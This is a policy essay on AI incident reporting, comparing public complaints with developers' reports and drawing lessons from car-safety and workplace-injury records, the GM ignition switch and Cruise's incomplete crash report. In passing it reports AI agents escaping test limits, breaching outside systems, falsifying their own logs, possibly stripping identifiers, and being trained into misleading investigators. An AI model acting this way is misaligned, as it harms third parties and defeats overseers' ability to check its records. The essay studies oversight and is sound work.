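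Its decision would depend heavily on the chance of somebody else exposing the incident. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure would cost a company $20 million, and that hiding the incident would cost $100 million if it came out and nothing if it didn't. A company that cared only about money would disclose when the chance of exposure was above:

20 ÷ 100 = 20%

If the incident were reportable in California, the maximum fine of $1 million would raise the cost of exposure to $101 million and lower that figure only to 19.8%. A fine of $100 million would lower it to 10%. An authority could achieve more by making discovery more likely, for example by requiring outside access to test records, than by adding another $1 million to the fine.

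Some incidents are much more likely to be exposed than others. An agent that edits a public website leaves evidence on a server its developer doesn't control. If an agent escapes its limits but stays inside the company's network, outsiders are unlikely to find out unless an employee tells them. Developers therefore have the least financial reason to disclose internal failures, which affected people cannot report either.

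The effect on trust is harder to measure. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for working with the company after the breach. OpenAI lost some of that goodwill when the DseWiki story broke six weeks later, because people had reason to wonder what else it had not disclosed.

### OpenAI's proposal for California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

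This definition would improve on the current law because it would not require a death or injury. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably Anthropic's three intrusions, but not the visa applications, which exposed no confidential information. It would probably also leave out DseWiki, since anyone can read and edit the site. One outside expert described the agents' attempts to tamper with the site as hacking, which OpenAI disputed. If Reuters' sources are right that officials had known about DseWiki for weeks by early September, OpenAI may have proposed a definition that excluded an incident it had not yet disclosed.

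A spokesperson for Cal OES, California's disaster agency, defended the existing threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable up to a point. AI companies deal with stolen laptops and fraudulent emails like any other business, and the agency would learn little from hearing about all of them.

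The Hugging Face breach was different because OpenAI's models carried out the attack. As Hoefer explains, the federal guidance published in October similarly distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. California could require a report whenever a developer's model acts on someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage. That rule would cover all four cases, but Cal OES would also have to read reports of many events as minor as an unfinished visa form.

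## What car safety and workplace injuries show about using both channels

AI reporting is too new to show how much an authority learns from each channel when it has both. Reporting on car safety and workplace injuries in the United States has a longer record. Drivers complain about dangerous cars while manufacturers file their own safety data, and injured workers claim compensation while their employers keep injury logs.

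### How drivers and manufacturers report to NHTSA

A driver whose engine cuts out on a highway can complain online or by phone to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency. Under a 2000 law, manufacturers must also send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter. For many problems they send only totals, such as the number of warranty claims about steering. They must give details of every claim or notice about a death or injury, and send copies of some technical reports on particular failures.

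NHTSA's defects office uses both consumer complaints and manufacturers' reports to decide what to investigate, and an investigation can lead to a recall. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found serious weaknesses in how the office handled both sources. The office received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, about 330 per working day. One employee screened them all, spending seconds on each, and passed about 10% to eight specialists. That employee estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the car and that about a quarter gave too little detail to show whether there was a safety problem.

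The companies' data had different faults. Manufacturers sorted failures into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire. NHTSA had the power to inspect companies' records but had never used it, and the office's director said it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked it about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014.

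### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "on" position while the car was moving, for example when the driver's knee knocked the keys. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

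NHTSA had been receiving evidence through both channels for more than a decade. The totals below come from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General and cover all kinds of problems with the recalled models, not only those involving the switch.

| | Complaints to NHTSA | Reports from GM |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 2003 to the recall | 9,266 | About 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports |
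| Reports of at least one death | 3 | About 90 |
| An early description of the fault | September 2003: engine shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | March 2005: a GM employee's car stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder |
| Category it went into | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch | Engine and engine cooling |

The complaint described the fault 18 months before the earliest comparable GM report that the auditors cite. But the complaints gave very little sign of how deadly these cars could be. Drivers who die cannot complain, and their families may be more likely to make a claim against the manufacturer than to complain to NHTSA. In 2011 the defects office compared 22 models with possible airbag problems. The Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the cars GM later recalled, ranked 15th for complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the companies'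 data.

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper put the two kinds of evidence together while investigating a fatal Cobalt crash in which the airbags had not opened. The trooper found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned and disabled the airbags. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June 2007, but categorised the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents, and neither noted the trooper's explanation.

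That September, another employee proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff later said the panel had misunderstood when the airbags should open. An airbag investigator had also argued that comparable cars drew complaints at a similar rate. In 2010 a screener considered reviving the proposal but dropped the idea because the complaint rate had fallen. NHTSA staff therefore twice treated an unremarkable complaint rate as a reason not to investigate fatal crashes.

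The company channel also failed because of a file format. In 2012, GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's analysis software could not read. NHTSA staff read only one of 13 later technical reports that may have concerned the ignition switch before the recall, and they did not notice the format problem until after it.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It also pointed out that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators had received more than 1.6 million records in ten years. More staff would have helped, but the trooper needed only a crash report and a search of public complaints. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so the case is better evidence of how an agency uses reports than of how honest companies are. A new AI office that receives both complaints and developers' reports could fail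 in the same way if different people read each and nobody compares them.

### Crash reports for automated driving

NHTSA needed faster and more specific information about automated driving than its early-warning data could provide. Those data arrive quarterly, include a death only after someone outside the company has made a claim or allegation, and do not identify cars with automated driving. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes directly to it. They must report any crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was hit, or an airbag went off, if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

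NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash after receiving notice of it, even if the company has not verified the information or disagrees with it. California's and New York's AI laws leave far more to the developer's judgment. Whether an airbag opened is much harder to dispute than whether the risk of a catastrophe increased. An AI law with a similarly clear trigger could require a report before anyone determines the cause.

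Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until June 2025, when the limit became five days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. New York's 72-hour limit for reporting AI incidents will likewise achieve little if the state's new office takes a week to read the reports.

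The 2025 changes also ended the requirement to report crashes in which a car with driver assistance was towed but nobody was badly hurt and no airbag opened. Consumer Reports argued in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that NHTSA should have focused on getting the data it needed instead of scaling back the requirements.

A manufacturer's report of a crash involving a privately owned car with driver assistance can depend on a complaint from the owner. Some of these cars send little data back to the manufacturer, which may not know about a crash until the owner gets in touch. If the owner does not mention that the system was on, the crash may never enter the database. Manufacturers that collect more data can appear to have more crashes because they know about more of them. An AI developer that searches its logs thoroughly could likewise appear to have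 more incidents, and a regulator that ranked companies by their number of incidents would give other developers a reason to search less thoroughly.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, GM's self-driving company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

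On a video call with NHTSA the next morning, Cruise employees did not mention the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. NHTSA received the full video the same day, yet Cruise's follow-up report on 11 October again omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

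California's regulators had a similar experience. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed the department a video that ended at the car's first stop. The department learned what happened next from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October. Eleven days later, it suspended Cruise's permit, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise announced that day that it had "proactively" shared the full video with the California Public Utilities Commission, but the commission found that statement inaccurate.

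Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and agreed to send it regular safety reports for at least two years. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and meet certain conditions for three years, in exchange for prosecutors not pursuing the charge. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the utilities commission imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Cruise was a driverless taxi company, so losing permission to run a commercial service in California probably hurt it more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million.

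The pedestrian might have been able to describe being dragged, but she could not have supplied what Cruise left out about its own technology, such as why the car had moved. The video and the contact between agencies mattered because neither depended on Cruise's written account. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent to the video would be the model's logs. None of the four questions on California's reporting portal asks for them, so a developer could submit a misleading summary without giving officials anything to check it against.

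### Estimating how many events both channels miss

GM's defect and Cruise's crash both eventually became known, but researchers can also estimate how many events never reach either channel. They use capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

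An AI authority could use complaints as one catch and developers' reports as the other. Suppose complaints reveal 80 events, developers report 50, and 20 events appear on both lists. The complaints caught 20 of the developers' 50 events, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all events, the 80 complaints represent 40% of the total, which must be 200. In general, if one list has n₁ events, the other has n₂, and m appear on both:

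estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 80 × 50 ÷ 20 = 200

The authority knows about 80 + 50 − 20 = 110 different events, which leaves an estimated 90 on neither list. With so few matches, chance could easily make the estimated total wrong by 60 in either direction. Statistical tests on complaints alone cannot produce such an estimate.

### Injuries missing from two American lists

*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied the method to injuries in six states from 1998 to 2001. One list came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which each year requests information from the injury logs of about 165,000 private workplaces. The other contained claims for workers' compensation, which replaces part of an injured worker's income.

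To make the lists comparable, the researchers included only injuries that made the worker miss more than three days of work, or seven in New Mexico, and left out industries with different reporting rules. They then matched records by details such as the worker's name, age and sex, the employer's address and the date of injury. A computer found 90% to 95% of the matches by looking for records that agreed on eight details. For the rest, software ranked the likely pairs and two people judged each one.

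In Minnesota, 112,251 injuries appeared in compensation claims, 117,154 in the employer survey and 75,916 in both. These totals scale up the survey's sample to represent more workplaces. The formula gives about 173,200 injuries, of which about 19,700 were on neither list. Boden and Ozonoff adjusted for differences between workers, injuries and employers, which changed the results only slightly. The table shows the adjusted shares of missed injuries.

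| State | Missed by compensation claims | Missed by employer survey | Missed by both | Missed by both if the lists are strongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 7% | 45% | 4% | 14% |
| West Virginia | 9% | 24% | 3% | 10% |
| Oregon | 23% | 44% | 12% | 32% |
| Wisconsin | 25% | 35% | 8% | 26% |
| New Mexico | 33% | 49% | 16% | 43% |
| Minnesota | 35% | 32% | 13% | 33% |

Across the six states, compensation claims missed more than 180,000 injuries and the employer survey missed almost 340,000. About 69,000 were in neither, so using both lists clearly helped. The claims were more complete than the survey in five states, but the survey was slightly more complete in Minnesota.

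Money may explain part of the difference. Workers lose income if they don't file a claim, but they lose nothing if their employer forgets to log the injury, so they have little reason to check the log. Boden and Ozonoff add that employers may worry a high injury rate will bring a safety inspection. The EU's AI complaint route promises no investigation or compensation, so if people report more when they get something in return, it could miss a larger share of harms than workers' compensation does.

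The last column matters because the formula assumes that an event's appearance on one list doesn't affect its chance of appearing on the other. This was probably untrue for workplace injuries. In some companies the same person fills in the survey and files the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never reports to a supervisor will seldom appear on either list. Both create more matches than the formula assumes, which makes the estimated total too low.

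Boden and Ozonoff could not measure the strength of this link, so they recalculated the results under different assumptions. For the last column, they assumed that the odds of an injury appearing in the claims were five times higher if it was also in the survey. This raised the estimated share of injuries missing from both lists in New Mexico from 16% to 43%. A population survey they cite found that 61% of injuries in Oregon in 2002 led to a claim. Their own estimate for Oregon was 77% if the lists were independent and 61% if they were strongly linked. The matching figures are some evidence of a strong link, but the population survey also counted minor injuries, which people are less likely to report.

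### Why the estimate could mislead an AI authority

Publicity could link the two AI lists in much the same way. A newspaper story about a chatbot may prompt people to complain and the developer to search its logs, while similar events that no journalist covers stay off both lists. In the example above, 60 events appeared only in complaints, 30 only in developers' reports and 20 in both. If the odds of a complaint were three times higher for events that developers reported, the number on neither list would be:

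3 × 60 × 30 ÷ 20 = 270

The total would then be 380 instead of 200. With odds five times higher, it would be 560.

The estimate can also be too high if the two channels catch different kinds of event. Suppose there are really 300 events. In 200 of them, AI harms members of the public. Complaints catch 40% of these, and developers report 10%. The other 100 happen inside AI companies. Nobody complains about those, and developers report 30%.

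| Kind of event | True number | In complaints | In developers' reports | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public | 200 | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Internal event | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All events | 300 | 80 | 50 | 8 |

The two lists still have 80 and 50 events, but they share only eight. The formula gives 80 × 50 ÷ 8 = 500 events, when there are really 300. If the authority treats the two kinds of event separately, it gets the correct answer of 200 for harm to the public (80 × 20 ÷ 8). For internal events it would have to divide by zero, so it would get no estimate.

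Boden and Ozonoff had good reason to think that an injury on one of their lists was more likely to be on the other, so they could treat their totals as minimums. An AI authority would face some errors that made its total too high and others that made it too low, and it might not know which were larger.

The authority would also need to recognise when two records describe the same event. If officials found only 10 of the 20 matches in the original example, the estimated total would double to 400. Workplace records contain names, dates and employers. A complaint about a chatbot may contain a name and a screenshot, while the developer's log, if there is one, has an account number and a model version. A mother complaining about her son's conversations may not know which account he used. The authority would need an identifier that both the complainant and the developer could see, such as a conversation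 number.

Cars already have a shared identifier, the vehicle identification number. NHTSA gives crash reports about the same event a shared incident number, but warns that this number may be wrong or unavailable when details such as the vehicle identification number are missing. Since 2025, generally only one company has to report each crash, unless another has different information. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Reducing duplicates is a sensible way to save work, but a capture–recapture estimate depends on them. If an AI authority told developers not to report events it had already heard about from the public, it would lose the matches it needed to estimate how many events it had missed.

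### Where cars and workers differ from AI

Authorities can count cars and workers. NHTSA's screeners divide complaints about a car model by the number of vehicles produced, which lets them compare a popular car with a rare one. To calculate a similar rate, an AI authority would first have to decide whether to count users, conversations or decisions. A developer may know how many people use its AI model each week, but that number would not include benefit claimants whose cases the model helps to score. Even NHTSA has difficulty calculating rates for automated driving, because its standing order does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far they travel.

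People in a car crash or a workplace accident also usually know that something happened to them. The drivers whose engines stalled could complain without knowing that the ignition switch was faulty. Many AI harms are more like occupational diseases that develop slowly. As Boden and Ozonoff point out, doctors seldom diagnose these diseases as work-related, and neither list will contain a case that nobody has diagnosed. A second list would likewise miss a wrongly ranked job applicant if nobody noticed the mistake.

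For an internal event with no victim, the second list would have to come from someone other than the public. Wei and Heim note that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other employees. An AI authority could similarly collect reports from developers' staff and from the contractors who run their tests, then compare them with the companies' official reports. If an event appeared only in the employees' reports, the authority could ask the company why it had not reported it. But employees and their company may rely on the same logs, so an event missing from those logs could easily be missing from both lists.

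## Ways of connecting the two channels

An authority that compares complaints with developers' reports can estimate how many events it has missed, but it can't identify them. To find them, it would have to use information from each channel to guide searches through the other while the evidence still exists. A complaint could prompt a developer to check its logs, and a developer's report could prompt letters to people who don't know they were affected. Few published proposals go that far, but several contain parts that such a system would need.

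### One system for three kinds of report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed that the United States collect reports of AI incidents in three ways. Companies and other organisations would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups could also report incidents, which Dixon and Frase call citizen reporting. All reports would go to a body independent of the company involved, such as a government agency.

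Their survey of other industries found weaknesses in both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents, probably because organisations had little reason to take part. A mandatory rule makes reluctant companies report, but only the events it lists. The public can report other harms, including those that appear only when a system is used in conditions its developer never tested. Under this scheme, the benefit claimant could file a report without having to show that a critical safety incident had occurred.

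A central authority would set minimum questions and a common way of classifying harm, which individual agencies could adapt. US states once adopted a shared list of serious medical events in different ways, which made it hard to build a national dataset. Dixon and Frase found the same problem when they compared the two main public databases of AI incidents, because each defined harm differently.

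This approach would require a good deal of federal coordination and impose new duties on companies. Dixon and Frase think a voluntary option might make companies less resistant. They also cite evidence that mandatory reporting is associated with higher reporting rates and fewer harmful events, but this may be only because organisations that already take safety seriously report more.

The proposed hybrid would make reports easier to compare, but it would not require anyone to follow up a report by looking for others. It also leaves out complaints made to the company itself, where harmed people often turn first.

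### Using a complaint to search the logs

A law could close that gap by requiring companies to preserve and search their records after a complaint. They would have to preserve the records first, since some developers delete logs after 30 days. The AI Office can already order a provider to preserve data, but only once an official has read the complaint and decided to act. Under an automatic rule, the complaint form would collect a case or conversation number and send it to the deployer and the developer. Both would then have to keep the matching records for, say, six months, even if the complaint later proved unjustified.

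A search takes more work and is more intrusive, so an official would order one only after reading the complaint. The company would look for the reported event and then for similar ones. Anthropic found three incidents in its own test runs in about two days once staff knew what to look for. This suggests that a specific complaint could make an old log much more useful.

### Telling the people affected

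A developer's report could also trigger a duty to tell those affected. Companies have been slow to do this voluntarily. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

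Dixon and Frase note that the cybersecurity rules for US federal agencies set a one-hour limit for notification and moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process. A first notice about an AI incident could likewise go out before the cause is known, and cover what happened and what the recipient can do.

But a deadline that starts when the company detects an event does not speed up detection. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false murder tip and told the police soon afterwards, so even telling them immediately would have saved only a week or two.

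The deployer would usually have to send the letters, because the developer seldom has the addresses. Companies could object that early notices will invite lawsuits and alarm people over events that turn out to be harmless. One answer is to limit individual letters to people who can act on the information, such as by appealing a decision, changing a password or seeing a doctor.

### An invented case

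Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI agent to process applications for rent support. A small supplier built the agent on a large developer's model. After an update on 1 February 2027, the agent starts marking applications as withdrawn whenever an uploaded document fails to open. On 9 February it does this to a tenant who uploaded a damaged scan of her lease. She finds out when she phones about the delay, and on 3 March an advice charity helps her complain.

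The complainant's case number goes to the housing office, the supplier and the developer the same day, and all three must keep the matching records. The developer would otherwise have deleted its copy on 11 March. An official reads the complaint on 15 March, sees that two other people have described the same problem and orders a search.

The supplier finds that the agent has marked 640 of 12,000 applications as withdrawn since the update. The housing office checks its phone and email records and finds that 90 of those applicants really had withdrawn. The agent therefore wrongly closed the other 550 applications, and only three of those applicants, about one in 183, complained.

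The developer reproduces the fault in its own tests and warns other customers with similar agents. Two of them find the same problem, and the developer then files an incident report covering all three customers. The report triggers notices, so the housing office reopens the 550 applicants' cases and writes to all of them, including any who never suspected that software was involved.

If the tenant had complained two weeks later, the developer would already have deleted its copy, and investigators would have had to rely on the housing office and the supplier. If the supplier had used zero data retention, the developer would have had no copy to preserve. If nobody had complained, the search would have started only if a company had noticed the pattern itself.

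### GovAI's seven recommendations

When an agent escapes during an internal test, there may be nobody to complain, so authorities also need better reports from developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that were breached and government evaluators. Kara takes this as a sign of important gaps in mandatory reporting regimes and makes seven recommendations, which the table compares with their likely costs.

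| Recommendation | What it would add | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Warnings from events that staff stopped in time | Many more reports; the Frontier Model Forum prefers mostly voluntary sharing |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Escapes by models that nobody outside can use yet | Companies would have to tell officials about unreleased models |
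| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Questions and dates that the company does not choose | Few people have the skills, and they would need access to confidential systems |
| Make agents easier to attribute | A way for victims to learn whose agent affected them | Agents may drop the identifier, and a careless design could expose users |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Records that investigators can check a company's account against | Storage, security and privacy |
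| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | Less legal risk for a company that comes forward | Victims could lose evidence or claims |
| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | A check that the company has fixed the problem | Staff time, and fear of revealing weaknesses to attackers |

Independent investigation would make the biggest difference. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose which period outside researchers could study, and that period left out the warning signs in May. The EU's rules do not require an outside inquiry. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Dixon and Frase propose a permanent agency, similar to the one that investigates US transport accidents, to examine significant AI incidents and recommend safety rules.

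Being able to trace an AI agent to its developer would help affected people most. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but could not tell whose it was. If agents carried an identifier that led to their developer, a website owner could send a complaint to the right company within hours. But an agent that had learned to hide its actions might remove the identifier, and so might anyone running an open-weight model.

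Preservation rules would need to keep records out of the agents' reach, since METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified theirs. The federal guidance from October already recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what agents did, as Hoefer explains, but it is voluntary. Dixon and Frase suggest a device, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that could store a snapshot of the model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. They expect companies to resist unless lawmakers settle concerns about proprietary data and security.

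### Who would pay for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would promise lighter penalties, or none, to a company that reports an incident early and honestly. In the earlier illustration, where disclosure costs $20 million and exposure costs $100 million, a company would disclose if the chance of exposure was above 20%. If a safe harbour cut the cost of disclosure to $12 million, the threshold would fall to 12%. An authority using penalties alone would have to raise the cost of exposure by about $67 million to get the same effect.

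It would also ease the fear of self-incrimination. The US Constitution protects individuals, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves, and an engineer who worries about prosecution may write down as little as possible.

People harmed by AI have good reason to be wary of a safe harbour for developers who report incidents. If it blocked private lawsuits, victims would lose the chance of compensation in order to encourage developers to report. A narrower version could reduce fines and keep the report itself out of court, without restricting victims' claims or the use of the underlying logs as evidence. It would protect companies less, so fewer might come forward.

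Kolt and colleagues propose another approach that would not change victims' rights. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages, as long as they took part in good faith. But a company that successfully concealed an incident would get its deposit back too.

### Reports from the rest of the supply chain

GovAI's proposals focus on frontier developers. Matias and Zhang, whose memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, think the size of a model's training run is the wrong test for agents. They would instead judge an agent by how independently it acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. A small model that can move money may well do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions.

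They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. If suppliers and deployers also had to report incidents, an authority would learn of failures that the model's developer could not see. In the invented case, the supplier would itself have had to report the 550 wrongly closed applications.

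The burden would fall on many small firms with no safety team, so Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They also want common standards for reports and for the analysis that follows an incident, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules would matter for any investigator who depends on a developer for money or access.

Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators should therefore compare a model's own account with records from other systems, including the victim's. This is a practical reason to connect the two channels even when the developer is honest.

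### Deciding which reports to read first

Each of these proposals would produce more reports. *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Under the guide's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The guide may have some influence on triage in practice, as one of its writers now works at Cal OES. Another contributor has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

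An authority deciding which reports to handle first would do well to ask whether the harm is continuing, whether evidence will soon be lost and whether the other channel contains a matching report. Ranking reports only by severity would tend to put developers' reports of dangerous capabilities at the top and complaints about refused benefits at the bottom. Ranking them by the number of similar reports would favour complaints and miss a single case of an AI agent escaping containment. A minor complaint may need attention before a contained, well-documented laboratory incident if the log needed to investigate it will be deleted in three days.

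The people who sort complaints need to be able to search developers' confidential reports for matching incidents. The Wisconsin trooper worked out what went wrong in the Cobalt crash by reading both a crash file and public complaints. AI officials who handle only one channel could not make that comparison.

The authority should also read a random sample of the reports it has set aside. If six of 200 turned out to be serious, it could expect about 150 serious reports among 5,000 set aside, and would know that its sorting rules needed work.

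### Employees who speak up

Some of the best evidence may come from people inside a company who disagree with its decision not to report. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply with its law, and enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

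LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law bars a company from retaliating against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law and tells the authorities. This covers a failure to report a critical safety incident. But the narrow definition of an incident limits this protection too. Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, so an employee who reported OpenAI's silence to the state might have had trouble showing that any law had been broken.

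A smaller group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. This group could include anyone in information security or only a few members of a safety team. The danger must meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

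Large developers in California must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. Contractors get no protection, even though frontier companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

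The EU's route is wider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure inbox at the AI Office for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, who can stay anonymous while exchanging messages with officials. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

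An insider can therefore expect more from the AI Office than the woman with the fake nude picture can. Insiders will be far fewer than members of the public, so the promise is easier to keep. Still, the Office could at least tell complainants within a fixed time whether it had opened a case.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems without waiting for an employee to take a personal risk. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work on a bank's premises. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

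OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could reveal internal failures that no member of the public would notice. But bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas AI companies grant evaluators access by agreement. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation for reporting a problem or helping a government investigation. A law could give them the right to tell an authority in confidence about a suspected reportable incident, whatever their contract allows them to publish. Companies might respond by giving evaluators less access, so the law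 would probably also have to guarantee a minimum.

There may soon be more evaluators. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that includes audits. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), company leaders and the chairs of the government's AI task force agreed on 3 December that the labs should hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is not binding, and auditors have a commercial reason to please the companies that hire them.

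### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

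The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to restrict what staff share with outsiders, even with an evaluator it trusts. But if Korbak's account is accurate, California's whistleblower law might not have helped, because it protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is a private nonprofit. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed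 in advance, would reduce that risk for both sides.

### Objections to linking the channels

Automatic preservation could subject companies to many demands based on weak complaints. The amount of work depends mainly on how many complaints lead to a search. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 complaints a year and spends ten minutes reading each one. That takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. If it orders searches in 2% of cases and each takes a company two days, the industry spends 400 working days on them. Large developers could handle that easily, but a small supplier with several searches at once might need more time.

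The privacy of logs is a more serious concern, because a jealous former partner could file a complaint to try to read someone's conversations with a chatbot. The company should therefore send its search results only to the authority, which would check the complainant's identity before releasing anything. Preserving individual records after a complaint is less intrusive than making companies keep everyone's conversations for years. Customers with zero data retention could hold the records themselves, although an authority would then have to trust them not to delete anything.

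Notices need not reveal trade secrets, because a tenant doesn't need a model's weights or training methods to challenge a closed application. Investigators may need technical details, and Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see the most sensitive ones. A public summary could still include what happened, how many people it affected and what the company changed.

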